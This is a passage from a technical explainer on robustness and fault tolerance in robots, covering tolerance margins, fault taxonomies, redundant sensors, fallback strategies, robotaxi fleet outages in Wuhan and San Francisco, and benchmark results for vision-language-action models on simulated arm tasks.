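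For rules that use only "and" and "always", the recipe gives the exact distance to a violation. For other rules, it can underestimate that distance. Suppose a robot must always be in at least one of two overlapping zones, which extend from −1 to 2 metres and from −2 to 1 metre along a corridor. A robot standing still at 0 would have to move 2 metres to leave both zones, but the recipe gives a margin of 1 metre.

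Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that a margin in space may not show how close a robot came to missing a deadline. Suppose the track robot must be on its charging pad, within 6 cm of the target, at some moment in the first 60 seconds. It reaches the pad after 20 seconds in one run and after 58 in another, and each time it stops at the pad's centre a second later. The space margin is 6 cm in both runs. Donzé and Maler add a time margin, which measures how far the events could shift before the verdict changes. The robot could have arrived up to 40 seconds later in the first run, but only 2 seconds later in the second, and still met the requirement.

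A margin describes one recorded run, but a disturbance gain can extend it to others. With k = 1.5, the gain is 3, so estimator errors of up to 2 cm never move the track robot more than 6 cm from where it would have been without them. If a person stands still beside the track and the error-free run has a margin of 15 cm, the rule holds for every sequence of such errors. The robot certainly tolerates any errors smaller than the margin divided by the gain, which is 5 cm with k = 1.5 and 15 cm with k = 0.5.

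Complex learned policies rarely have a known gain, so researchers search for failures instead. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a controller's tolerance as the set of deviations under which a temporal-logic rule still holds, and uses simulations to look for small deviations that break the rule. Each one found limits the size of the tolerated set, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the robot tolerates all small deviations.

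### A map of camera positions

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) maps the conditions that current VLA models tolerate. The models learned from recordings of a real arm with one camera on its wrist and another mounted nearby. In simulation, the arm had to put a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl while the researchers varied the lighting, the textures, and the positions of the cameras and objects.

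The strongest of the three models, π<sub>0.5</sub>, succeeded in 85% of trials when the external camera had moved and in 60% when the wrist camera had moved. One of the other models succeeded in 45% and 25% of these trials, respectively, and the other in 50% and 10%. Yang and colleagues describe the models as robust to lighting, with success rates of 90 to 100%, but this is true mainly of π<sub>0.5</sub>. The weakest model succeeded in 70% of trials in dim light and in none with strong shadows or overexposure.

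To map the trial results, the researchers train a network to estimate how far the cameras had typically moved in successful runs. These displacements cluster tightly around zero for the wrist camera but spread more widely for the external camera. An operator could conclude that the wrist camera's mounting needs more frequent checks.

The map gives only relative success rates, which aren't enough to determine the tolerated set. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time at every camera position has the same flat map as one that succeeds 90% of the time at every position. Multiplying the map's values by the overall success rate gives absolute rates. If a policy succeeds in 60% of trials spread evenly over the range, and zero displacement is 1.5 times as common among the successes as among all trials, then its success rate at zero displacement is 90%. Once someone chooses the lowest acceptable rate,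 the tolerated set is all the positions where the policy succeeds at least that often.

### When a larger set is not better

The size of a set depends on how one measures it. Changing only the units, such as from metres to centimetres, doesn't affect the fraction of the range that a policy tolerates, because the tolerated set and the whole range grow by the same factor. But switching from a linear to a logarithmic scale can reverse the ranking of two policies. *ROBOGATE* varies the object's mass from 0.05 to 2 kg on a logarithmic scale. Suppose one policy handles every mass up to 0.5 kg and another handles every mass above it. The second policy tolerates more of the range on a linear scale (77% against 23%), but the first tolerates more on a logarithmic scale (62% against 38%).

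Adding quantities with different units causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues combine a camera's shift in metres and its rotation in radians into a single distance with equal weights, so a shift of 10 cm counts as much as a rotation of about 6 degrees. If they had measured shifts in centimetres with the same weights, the rotation would hardly have counted. Temporal-logic margins also have this problem when "and" joins a rule about distance in metres to a rule about force in newtons.

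One fix is to publish the set itself in physical units instead of a single score, and to rank one design above another only when its set contains the other's. If a single distance is necessary, its weights can reflect how much each change affects the task. For an object half a metre from the camera, rotating the camera by 0.1 radians shifts the object's apparent position by about 5 cm, roughly as much as moving the camera 5 cm sideways, so a radian should count as half a metre. Testers should also fix the scale and the range beforehand, since on the track a range of ±1 cm would give both k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 a score of 100%.

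An average cost can also hide rare disasters, which is a more dangerous flaw. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, an ordinary run costs 0.01 and a crash costs 1. A robot that crashes in 1% of its runs has an average cost of 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, so it passes, while a slightly slow robot that never crashes but costs 0.06 per run fails.

Comparing whole distributions instead of averages can also miss rare crashes. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, compare the distribution of a system's behaviour with and without a disturbance at each moment. They call a program reliable if the two distributions stay within a tolerance throughout, and adaptable if they come within it after a given time. They measure the distance between two distributions as the smallest average change that turns one into the other.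 If crashes raise the penalty from 0 to 1 in 1% of runs, this distance is only 0.01, so a check with a tolerance of 0.05 would miss them.

A better fix is to limit the probability of a crash directly. Deglurkar and colleagues note that other statistics can replace the average, and their separate method for deriving requirements on individual modules already limits the probability of a high cost. *ROBOGATE* counts any collision as a safety violation and allows none, whatever the average. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses a similar idea in training, where it searches for the policy with the largest safe operating region and judges each candidate by its worst outcome in that region.

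Rare crashes also take many runs to find. If a robot crashes in 1% of its runs, 15 runs have an 86% chance of including no crash. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1%, engineers need 299 independent runs without a crash in each condition they make the claim about.

Finally, a large set can leave out the conditions that matter most. A warehouse robot that tolerates all but the darkest tenth of a brightness range scores 90%, but it is useless on a night shift with the lights off. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs would correct this score, but the result would measure reliability rather than robustness, so rare conditions would barely affect it. It is safer to name the conditions that the robot must tolerate, check that the set contains all of them, and report the weighted size separately. Impossible events can also inflate the set, so Meira-Góes and colleagues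 let the analyst exclude deviations that could not physically occur.

### Choosing between a set and a gain

A tolerated set is the better choice when a disturbance has no meaningful size, as with a new tablecloth or an unexpected keystroke. It also suits requirements that a robot either meets or doesn't. For the glass on the table, the set can contain the conditions under which the glass doesn't break. Engineers can estimate such a set from trials alone, so the method works for a VLA model whose equations nobody can write down.

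A disturbance gain is better than a tolerated set for errors that change at every step, because one inequality covers every possible sequence of errors. It also describes what happens just beyond the acceptable limit. Two robots that both tolerate errors of up to 3 cm have identical tolerated sets, but at 3.1 cm one may stop a millimetre too far away while the other drives off a table.

The number of trials needed also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Testing every combination of ten values for each of *ROBOGATE*'s eight parameters would require 100 million runs, so *ROBOGATE* concentrates its trials near the boundary between success and failure. This locates the boundary more precisely but makes it easier to miss a small region of failure deep inside the apparently safe area.

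## When a component fails

A dead motor or a frozen camera has no natural size, so engineers usually list the faults to consider and state what the robot must still do under each. To write that list, they need to distinguish faults inside the robot from the incorrect behavior that follows.

### Faults, errors and failures

The usual vocabulary goes back to a joint committee that began in 1980. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined three of the terms as follows.

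- Failure: the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- Error: a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- Fault: the actual or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose the camera cable on the track robot is loose. This is a fault, but it stays dormant as long as the cable makes contact. When a jolt breaks the contact, the software keeps the last image in memory, which is an error. The estimator then fails, reporting 20 cm at every step. For the robot, this failure is a fault. The robot fails only if it breaks its requirement, for instance by knocking over the glass behind the target. If the image freezes while the robot is standing at the target, the estimate stays correct and neither the estimator nor the robot fails.

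The terms "fault" and "failure" are easier to apply to a loose cable than to a neural network. Suppose a pedestrian detector must be right on 99% of test images, passes that test, and then misses a person in fog. The computer works, the program runs as written, and the weights are those that training produced. The miss doesn't violate the specification either, because it allows one wrong answer in a hundred. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for, not by its written description, so the miss is still a failure, and the fault may lie in a specification that left out fog. They concede that people may recognise such failures only afterwards and may dispute them. When a learned component fails, the fault could often lie in any of several places, including the training data, the specification and the decision to rely on one camera. Sometimes the detector has no fault,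 as when a van hides the person and no detector could give the right answer from that image.

A component's failure acts as a fault on everything that uses its output, so engineers can list "the detector misses a person for up to one second" as a fault without settling why it happens. The reason matters when someone has to repair the detector.

### What a claim of fault tolerance contains

ISO/IEC 25010, a software quality standard, defines fault tolerance as the degree to which a system operates as intended despite hardware or software faults. Kazman, Bianco and colleagues (2021) quote this and several related definitions in *Robustness*, and object that none includes a criterion for deciding whether a system satisfies the definition.

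A precise claim of fault tolerance starts with a list F of faults and combinations of faults. For each entry φ, the designer names a requirement R<sub>φ</sub>, which may be weaker than the normal one. The robot is fault tolerant over F if, for every φ in F, it satisfies R<sub>φ</sub> no matter when φ occurs. A list for a delivery drone with six rotors might look like this.

| Fault | What must still hold |
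|---|---|
| One rotor stops | The parcel arrives, at most 10 minutes late |
| The camera fails | The drone lands at the nearest prepared site, with the parcel on board |
| One rotor stops and the camera fails | The drone comes down within a minute, away from people |

The table does not cover two stopped rotors. A robot that tolerates each of two faults alone may not tolerate both together, just as the hospital robot could not cope with trolleys in both corridors, so the table also needs a separate row for a stopped rotor with a failed camera. Ten possible faults form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Designers can leave out extremely unlikely combinations, but only if the faults are independent.

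In terms of Freiesleben and Grote's formula, a fault is another kind of modifier, and fault tolerance is robustness over a list of faults. Avižienis and colleagues use "robustness" more narrowly, to mean dependability under faults from outside the system. A dead motor would not count as such a fault, so a supplier who follows their usage could call a drone robust without having considered its motors.

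### Continuing, continuing with less, and stopping

The drone's three rows are ordered from most to least demanding. Car engineers describe systems as fail-operational, fail-degraded or fail-safe. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) set out to define these terms consistently in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. Roughly, a fail-operational robot continues its task, a fail-degraded robot continues with less speed, accuracy or range, and a fail-safe robot abandons the task and reaches a safe state. A safe state is one in which the robot can stay, without unacceptable harm, until help arrives. A hovering drone is not in a safe state, because its battery is running down.

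Terms for how a system fails also vary in meaning. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Such a system need not stop when it fails. They call a system fail-silent if it stops producing output when it fails. Silence is useful inside a robot because other components can notice a missing message more easily than a wrong one, but it may not be safe for the robot as a whole. Schmid (2021) makes this point about highly automated driving, in which the driver no longer watches the traffic constantly. If the steering computer stops sending output on a motorway, the car is left with no one steering it.

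The level can differ between components of the same robot. A car that is allowed to end its trip early still needs working brakes and steering to reach the side of the road, so those have to be fail-operational for the car to be fail-safe.

### Spares that fail together

A robot can keep working after a component fails if it carries a spare. Suppose the track robot has three position estimators and uses the middle of their three readings. If two of the readings are within 2 cm of the truth, the middle one is too, whatever the third one is. The robot's earlier limits on lasting deviation (2 cm with k = 0.5 and 6 cm with k = 1.5) therefore still hold if one estimator freezes.

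How often this helps depends on whether the estimators' failures share a cause. If each fails on 1% of trips, independently of the others, two or more fail on the same trip only about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each estimator's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once, the figure rises to about 0.12%. If all the failures have a shared cause, such as fog, it is 1%, the same as with a single estimator.

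Running three copies of one network on three computers protects the robot if a computer breaks, but not if the network misreads an image, because all three copies misread it in the same way. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary software. Identical copies can cope with random hardware failures, but a design fault that reliably reappears under the same conditions calls for separately designed versions.

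Separately designed networks can still fail for the same reasons. If engineers collected the training images for both by day, neither network has learned what the target looks like at night. If the same people labelled both sets, both networks learn the same labelling mistakes. The networks may also use the same camera, so a dirty lens affects both. Even when separate teams build the networks, independent faults, especially omissions, can lead to similar errors. For example, both teams may forget to account for fog.

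Engineers can measure part of this overlap by running both networks on the same recordings. Suppose each network misses the target in 100 of 10,000 images. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss it in about one image. If both miss it in 60, the second network catches the target in only 40 of the images the first one misses. The count covers only the recorded conditions, so without recordings in fog it doesn't measure how often both networks miss the target there. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as a counter on the wheels, is often a better backup than another network, although a battery failure may still disable both the sensor and the first network if they share a battery.

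With only two estimators, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is right. That may be enough information to stop the robot, but not to keep it running. With three, the vote masks the first failure, so the robot seems to work normally until a second estimator fails. The software therefore has to report the first failure when it happens.

### A frozen estimator

Now suppose the track robot has a single estimator, which is accurate until it freezes. One reading, taken at a distance x from the target, then drives n successive steps. Each step covers kx, so the remaining distance is

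x − nkx = (1 − nk)x.

With k = 0.5 and a reading of 20 cm, the robot's distances from the target after each step are 10, 0, −10, −20 and −30 cm. It reaches the target on the second step and then passes it. After the fourth step it is as far away as when it started, and after the fifth it is farther. With k = 1.5, the distances are −10 and −40 cm, so it is farther away than when it started after only two steps. After n steps, the robot is closer than when it started exactly when nk is between 0 and 2.

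The same condition decides whether the robot converges when its camera delivers a new image only once every n steps. With k = 0.5, one image every three steps is enough, since the robot halves its distance with each image. With one image every four steps, it moves between 20 and −20 cm forever. With k = 0.1, the robot can use the same image for 19 steps and still end closer than it started, but after 20 steps it is back at its starting distance. Reducing k from 0.5 to 0.1 did not reduce the worst lasting deviation under bounded errors, but it lets the robot tolerate much longer outages.

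Whether an outage is too long therefore depends on the controller, the requirement and the reading at which the sensor froze. A guarantee in a camera's data sheet that no freeze lasts more than three steps might be enough for one controller and useless for another. If the glass stands 4 cm past the target and the reading froze at 20 cm, the robot with k = 0.5 hits the glass on the third step. If the reading froze at 2 cm, the robot moves only 1 cm per step and reaches the glass on the sixth.

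A temporary fault can also have a permanent effect. Suppose again that the camera recognises the target only from 30 cm or less and the estimator outputs 0 beyond that. With k = 0.5, if the camera freezes when the robot is 20 cm from the target, the robot is 40 cm past the target after six steps. When the camera recovers, the robot is outside its region of attraction and stays there.

### Switching while the fallback can still work

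If the software detects that the reading is old, it can count wheel turns and subtract the distance driven from the last good reading instead of repeating it. If the wheels travel 10% further than the counter indicates, a robot that lost its camera 20 cm from the target ends up about 2 cm past it. This fallback lets the robot continue with less accuracy. A simpler fallback is to stop at once.

Every fallback has a set B of states from which it can meet its reduced requirement. The switch is in time only if the robot is in B when the fallback takes control, which may be well after the fault occurred. For a car whose fallback is to brake, B depends on the car's speed and the length of clear road ahead. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If one second passes between the fault and the braking, it needs another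 10 metres. A car that could lose its camera at any moment must therefore keep 20 metres clear ahead at this speed, even while everything works. At twice the speed it needs 60 metres. The fallback thus limits normal driving, because a car that keeps less clear road than this may be unable to stop in time after a fault.

On the track, stopping immediately saves the glass only if the robot has not yet reached it. If the reading freezes at 20 cm, the robot must stop before the third step when k = 0.5 and before the twelfth when k = 0.1. This assumes that a runtime monitor detects the fault, which is harder when the estimator gives plausible but wrong values than when it gives none.

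Switching back also needs a rule, because two controllers that are each stable can still drive the robot away from its target if the software alternates between them. For example, a robot's state might be two numbers, p and q. Under the normal controller, the next p is 2q and the next q is 0. Under the fallback, the next p is 0 and the next q is 2p. Either controller alone brings any state to zero in two steps. But if the robot starts with p = 0 and q = 1 and switches controllers at every step, beginning with the normal one, the nonzero number grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. A monitor whose output keeps changing can cause this pattern. In this example, staying with one controller for at least two steps after each switch brings the state to zero.

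### Robots that fall when they stop

"When in doubt, stop" works for the track robot because it can stand still without active control, but a two-legged robot must keep balancing even when standing still. ISO is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". The draft defines such a robot as one that "requires an active control in order to remain balanced" and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels.

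A legged robot can be modelled roughly as a rigid pole with all its mass 1 metre above the ground, pivoting freely at its feet. If its power fails while it is motionless and leaning by 1 degree, it leans by 10 degrees about a second later and soon afterwards hits the floor or a person standing beside it. Locking the joints instead of cutting the power may help if both feet are flat on the ground, but not halfway through a stride.

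To stop safely, this robot has to finish its step and then kneel or sit down, with the balance controller running throughout. It needs power, joint sensors and a working computer to reach that safe state. If the learned component is the policy that chooses where to walk, a separate balance controller can take over when the policy fails. If a single network handles both walking and balance, there may be nothing left to take over when it fails.

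As of June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid that does housework in private homes.

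### Fleets that stop all at once

A car can stop without falling over, but stopping isn't safe everywhere. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

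数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform. The loss reportedly triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was, and several rear-end collisions followed. Police reported no injuries. The lost-connection explanation remains unconfirmed because Baidu had still not published the specific cause by the time service had resumed in some outer districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

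If it is correct, every car carried out its fallback as designed, and the designers' mistake was to judge that fallback one car at a time. A hundred cars would almost never block the roads at once for unrelated reasons, but if they all halt whenever they lose a shared connection, such a blockage is as likely as the loss of that connection. The final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, which 数智研究社 also describes, requires the car's own system to handle the situation when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This removes the connection as a shared cause, provided the local fallback is better than halting in the lane.

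The San Francisco power cut led to a similar result without a broken connection. Waymo (2026) reported to California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours went smoothly, but at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Over the whole period it logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car ended up driving on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals.

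Such a backlog can build up even if no car or staff member makes a mistake. Suppose 800 cars each need an answer after every 5 minutes of driving, and the staff can give 40 answers a minute. Each car then gets one answer every 20 minutes, so it drives for 5 minutes and waits for 15, and three quarters of the fleet is standing still. If the cars need answers half as often, they still wait 10 minutes each time. If 650 of them leave the streets, the other 150 make at most 30 requests a minute and the staff can keep up.

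Waymo's remedies change the same quantities. It took cars off the streets that evening and has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify the cars of a regional power outage, so that they send fewer requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The delay the fleet can tolerate depends on its whole loop, including the remote staff, just as the freeze the track robot can tolerate depends on its whole loop.

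The people responsible for clearing up afterwards depended on the same overloaded staff. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transport authority (SFCTA), records Waymo's explanation that the surge also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. Waymo's filing says these crews moved two cars by hand. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing that crews were becoming "default roadside assistance".

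A "safe state", which the car industry calls a "minimal risk condition", has no agreed minimum standard. Smith has argued for years that it needs one. In his view, a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't be classed as able to manage without a driver's help. A fleet also needs its own requirement, for example that no single fault may leave more than five cars standing in traffic lanes within one kilometre. Testing one car can't show whether the fleet meets such a requirement.

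### Repairs that change the loop

Replacing the failed part doesn't always restore the robot. In slides published by SERC, an American research centre for systems engineering, Tyler Cody and colleagues argue that maintenance changes a machine's behaviour and can therefore break a model trained on the old behaviour. Their example is the repair of a hydraulic actuator. A new gripper that is shinier than the worn one could have a similar effect on a policy that uses images from a wrist camera.

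Suppose the drive of the robot on the track has worn so that the robot covers only 70% of each commanded distance. A policy that learned on this robot to reach the target in one step commands about 1.43 times the reported distance, because 0.7 × 1.43 is 1. After a technician fits a new drive, the robot overshoots by 43% of the distance at every step, and its disturbance gain rises from 1 to 2.5. If the old drive had covered only half of each commanded distance, the policy would have learned k = 2, and the repaired robot would jump back and forth across its target forever. The technician has to test the new drive and the policy together before the robot goes back to work, because the drive would pass any test of the drive alone and the policy has not changed since it passed its own test.

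## When sensors report wrongly

After the repair, the robot's sensors were right but its drive had changed. Sensors can also be wrong while the drive works, as when a reading freezes. Other sensor errors of the same size in centimetres can affect the control loop very differently, and some are much harder to detect.

### What each kind of error does to the loop

Noise is error that varies randomly between readings, while bias is error that stays the same. If the track robot's estimator has independent noise with a root-mean-square size of 2 cm, the robot wanders around its target at a root-mean-square distance of 2 × √(k/(2 − k)) cm. Reducing k from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers this from about 1.2 cm to 0.5 cm, because a small k averages the noise over many readings. Reducing k doesn't lessen the effect of bias, because averaging can't remove an error that every reading shares. *RobustVLA* (2025) makes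 the same distinction for a robot's commands, and links bias to worn actuators.

A delayed reading was correct some steps ago, so the robot keeps driving towards the target after reaching it. With k = 0.5, the robot overshoots but still converges if the readings are two steps old. If they are three steps old, a robot that starts 20 cm short of the target swings to 25 cm past it, then to 30 cm short, and the swings keep growing. With k = 0.1, the robot still converges with a delay of 15 steps, but with k = 1.5 it doesn't converge even with a delay of one step.

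When a reading is lost, the effect depends on what the software uses in its place. If the software repeats the last reading, the robot behaves as it does with a frozen camera. If it substitutes zero, the track robot pauses for only one step, because zero means it has arrived. For a robot arm, zero may be a position far from the arm's actual position.

A miscalibrated sensor responds to the true quantity but converts it into a reading incorrectly. An estimator that always reads 20% too high has the same effect as raising k by 20%, so the robot still stops at its target unless k was already above 1.67. On a robot that drives across a floor, the camera may also be rotated relative to the wheels. If this sends every movement 25 degrees off course and k = 0.5, each step leaves 59% of the distance instead of 50%, so the robot curves in towards its target. But if it drives 20 cm to the target on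 a single reading, it ends up 8.7 cm away from it. Feedback corrects this miscalibration only if the robot takes new readings often enough.

An attacker can choose errors to suit the robot's position. The disturbance gain allows for the worst possible sequence of errors, so it covers this case as long as the errors stay within the assumed limit. But an attacker may be able to exceed that limit. For example, if someone puts a copy of the target 10 cm further along the track and the camera picks out the copy, the robot stops at the copy.

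### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose a counter on the track robot's wheels accurately measures how far it drives. When the robot drives 10 cm, the distance reported from the camera should fall by 10 cm. If the camera has frozen, the reported distance doesn't change, and if the estimator reads 20% too high, it falls by 12 cm. Delayed readings fall too late, and noisy ones scatter. Software can detect all of these faults by comparing the two sensors, but some only while the robot is moving. At a standstill, a frozen or delayed reading looks the same as a correct one.

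This test does not detect a constant bias. If the estimator always reads 2 cm too high, its report falls from 22 to 12 cm while the true distance falls from 20 to 10 cm, so both change by the 10 cm that the wheel counter records. The test misses the copied target for the same reason. Detecting either requires a sensor that measures position in another way, such as a switch at the true target. An attacker can also shift the reading by a tenth of a millimetre per step, which ordinary noise would hide, and move the robot a metre off in 10,000 steps.

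*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for robots that work from camera images. An observable fault changes at least one image for the same arm and object positions. A latent fault leaves all the images unchanged and affects the policy only through the arm's motion or its reported position. Some latent faults can still be detected over time. For example, the policy may command a movement to the left, and later images show the arm moving at an angle. A policy that uses only the current image can't compare its commands with the motion that follows. The policy described in *Reflective VLA* (2026) also receives its recent commands and the images that followed them, which gives it the information needed for this comparison.

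### Eleven changes to one robot arm

Cui and colleagues measured how such faults affect nine VLA models on LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tasks in which an arm handles household objects, for example by putting a bowl on a plate. They kept the tasks the same and changed the robot's hardware or set-up in eleven ways, each at five severities. They ran 500 episodes per condition, for a total of 881,500.

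The eight models tested on all four groups of tasks had a pooled success rate of 0.932 without any change. The rate fell to 0.914 at the lowest severity, then to 0.845, 0.767, 0.591 and 0.509 as severity increased. The table gives the pooled results at the middle severity.

| Change | Size at middle severity | Visible in the images? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the scene camera | 20° around the workspace, and nearer or farther | Yes | 0.448 |
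| Direction of the scene camera | 10° | Yes | 0.596 |
| Position of the robot's base | 5 cm and 10° | Yes | 0.692 |
| Direction in which commands take effect | 10° | No | 0.752 |
| Scene camera's field of view | 8° wider or narrower | Yes | 0.777 |
| Control rate | 50 commands per second instead of 20 | No | 0.786 |
| Table height (two groups of tasks only) | 4 cm | Yes | 0.846 |
| Size of the gripper pads | 15% | Only close up | 0.846 |
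| Position of the wrist camera | 4° and 10 mm | Yes | 0.890 |
| Strength of commands | 20% too strong or too weak | No | 0.908 |
| Noise in the reported arm position | 10 mm and 2° | No | 0.931 |

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also found camera viewpoint to be among the most damaging changes. But the ranking depends on how large the researchers made each change, since there is no common scale for comparing the severity of 10 mm of noise with that of moving a camera by 20 degrees. At the next severity level, the control rate drops to 5 commands per second, and this becomes the most damaging change, with a success rate of 0.153.

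Much of that loss comes from acting on old images. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models, carries out eight commands per image, which take 0.4 seconds at the normal rate and 1.6 seconds at the slow one. When Cui and colleagues kept the slow rate but gave the model a new image every 0.4 seconds, its success rose from 10% to 80% of its normal level.

The tasks were still possible under these faults. When the researchers replayed human demonstrations with the commands corrected for a known error in direction or strength, the replays succeeded about as often as without the fault. The policies were not given this information about the error. Their success rates without faults also predicted their robustness poorly. X-VLA had the highest rate without faults, at 0.976, but ranked sixth of eight when success rates were averaged over all the changes.

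The large number of episodes makes the results look more precise than they are, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating every episode as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.765–0.769 at the middle severity, but treating each task as one unit widens it to 0.742–0.789.

### The same noise in two places

Noise in the reported arm position did almost no harm, and further experiments on OpenVLA-OFT explain why. When Cui and colleagues replaced the reported position with random or frozen values on one group of ten tasks, the success rate was 0.970, the same as with correct values. They then left the report unchanged and added noise to the position estimate that the arm's motor controller uses. The success rate was 0.980 with 5 mm of noise, 0.890 with 1 cm and 0.470 with 2 cm. With 2 cm of noise only in the report, it was 0.960.

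OpenVLA-OFT's camera images show the arm, and its output barely depends on the reported position. Adding 5 cm of noise to that position changed its first command by only about 7% of a typical command's size. The motor controller has no camera, so it turns errors in its own estimate into wrong movements.

The track robot shows how the place where an error enters changes the disturbance gain. Suppose the software gives a faulty sensor a weight w, so that

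next x = x − k(x + we).

The gain from that sensor's error is then w times the earlier gain, or zero if the software ignores the sensor. If the error instead adds directly to the movement, next x = x − kx + e, and the gain is 1/(1 − |1 − k|). With k = 0.5, errors of up to 2 cm cause a lasting deviation of at most 2 cm when they enter through the estimator (with w = 1) and 4 cm when they enter through the drive. These limits are 2 cm and 20 cm with k = 0.1, and 6 cm and 4 cm with k = 1.5, so which entry point is worse depends on k. A claim that a robot is "robust to 2 cm of position noise" is therefore incomplete without the point where the noise enters.

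A policy may also be insensitive to a sensor's errors because it makes little use of that sensor. Three of the nine models never pass the reported position to the network. Two of them, NORA and MolmoAct, had identical results with and without noise. The third, LingBot-VA, scored 2 percentage points higher with the strongest noise, a difference that Cui and colleagues could not explain and do not count as a response to the noise. For other models, the position may add little that the images don't already show. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one model that differ only in how they use the robot's reported position and gripper state. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, the version without this information succeeded in 54.6% of runs, and the best version with it succeeded in 57.7%. *CondenseVLA* (2026) lists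 a model that reaches 96.3% on LIBERO without this information, compared with 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, which uses it, although the two models' training also differed.

X-VLA does rely on the reported position, because it commands absolute positions for the hand instead of small movements. With the strongest noise in the reported position (5 cm and 8 degrees), its success rate fell from 0.976 to 0.777, by far the largest drop among the nine models. But when commands took effect in the wrong direction or at the wrong strength, its success rate averaged 0.968 across all severities. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed goal lets the controller keep correcting the remaining distance, whereas errors in small movements can add up. Frequent correction also helped the floor robot with the twisted camera. However, X-VLA's training also differs from that of the other models, so the comparison doesn't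 isolate the effect of a fixed goal.

None of this shows that a VLA-controlled arm can tolerate a faulty joint sensor. Cui and colleagues point out that such a fault would normally corrupt both the report and the controller's own estimate. The result from corrupting only the report therefore understates the damage.

### What varied images do not teach

A common way to make a policy more robust is to train it on altered images. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on the disturbances in *LIBERO-Plus*, which include moved cameras. Averaged over all severities, this raised the success rate from 0.590 to 0.787 when the scene camera had moved and from 0.701 to 0.867 when it pointed the wrong way.

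OFT-Plus's training did not help with faults that the images don't show. When commands took effect in the wrong direction, OFT-Plus scored 0.663 and OpenVLA-OFT 0.673. The training did not help with a moved wrist camera either (0.723 against 0.730), although that fault is visible, because it had varied only the scene camera. *RobustVLA*, which tests 17 disturbances, likewise found that visually robust models were no more robust to other kinds of disturbance. A supplier who tested only the scene camera could report a large improvement without noticing that the model handled these other faults no better.

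### A benchmark that seems to disagree

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA models on the same 40 tasks. It applied 22 disturbances to the images, instructions, reported state, commands and surroundings, each at three severities, for a total of 93,800 runs. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, noise in the hand's position was the second most damaging disturbance, after blocked images. With this noise, the models kept on average 39% of their normal success rate. OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 92.5% of undisturbed runs, fell to 52% with the mildest noise (1 cm and 5 degrees) and to 11.5% with 5 cm and 15 degrees. In *LIBERO-RIG*, it still succeeded in about 95% of runs with the strongest noise (5 cm and 8 degrees). The size of the noise can't explain this difference, because the model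 did worse in *LIBERO-MOR* even when the noise was smaller.

The most likely explanation is that the noise enters in a different place. One of the seven models, CogACT, takes only images and an instruction as input (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024, *CogACT*). Noise in the position reading should therefore have no effect on it, but its success rate fell from 94% to 38.5% at the middle severity. Unless the version adapted for LIBERO also takes the position as input, the noise must have affected the arm's actual motion, as in Cui and colleagues' second experiment, which produced losses of roughly similar size. However, Chen and colleagues describe this disturbance as a change to the policy's input, so only checking their code could settle the question.

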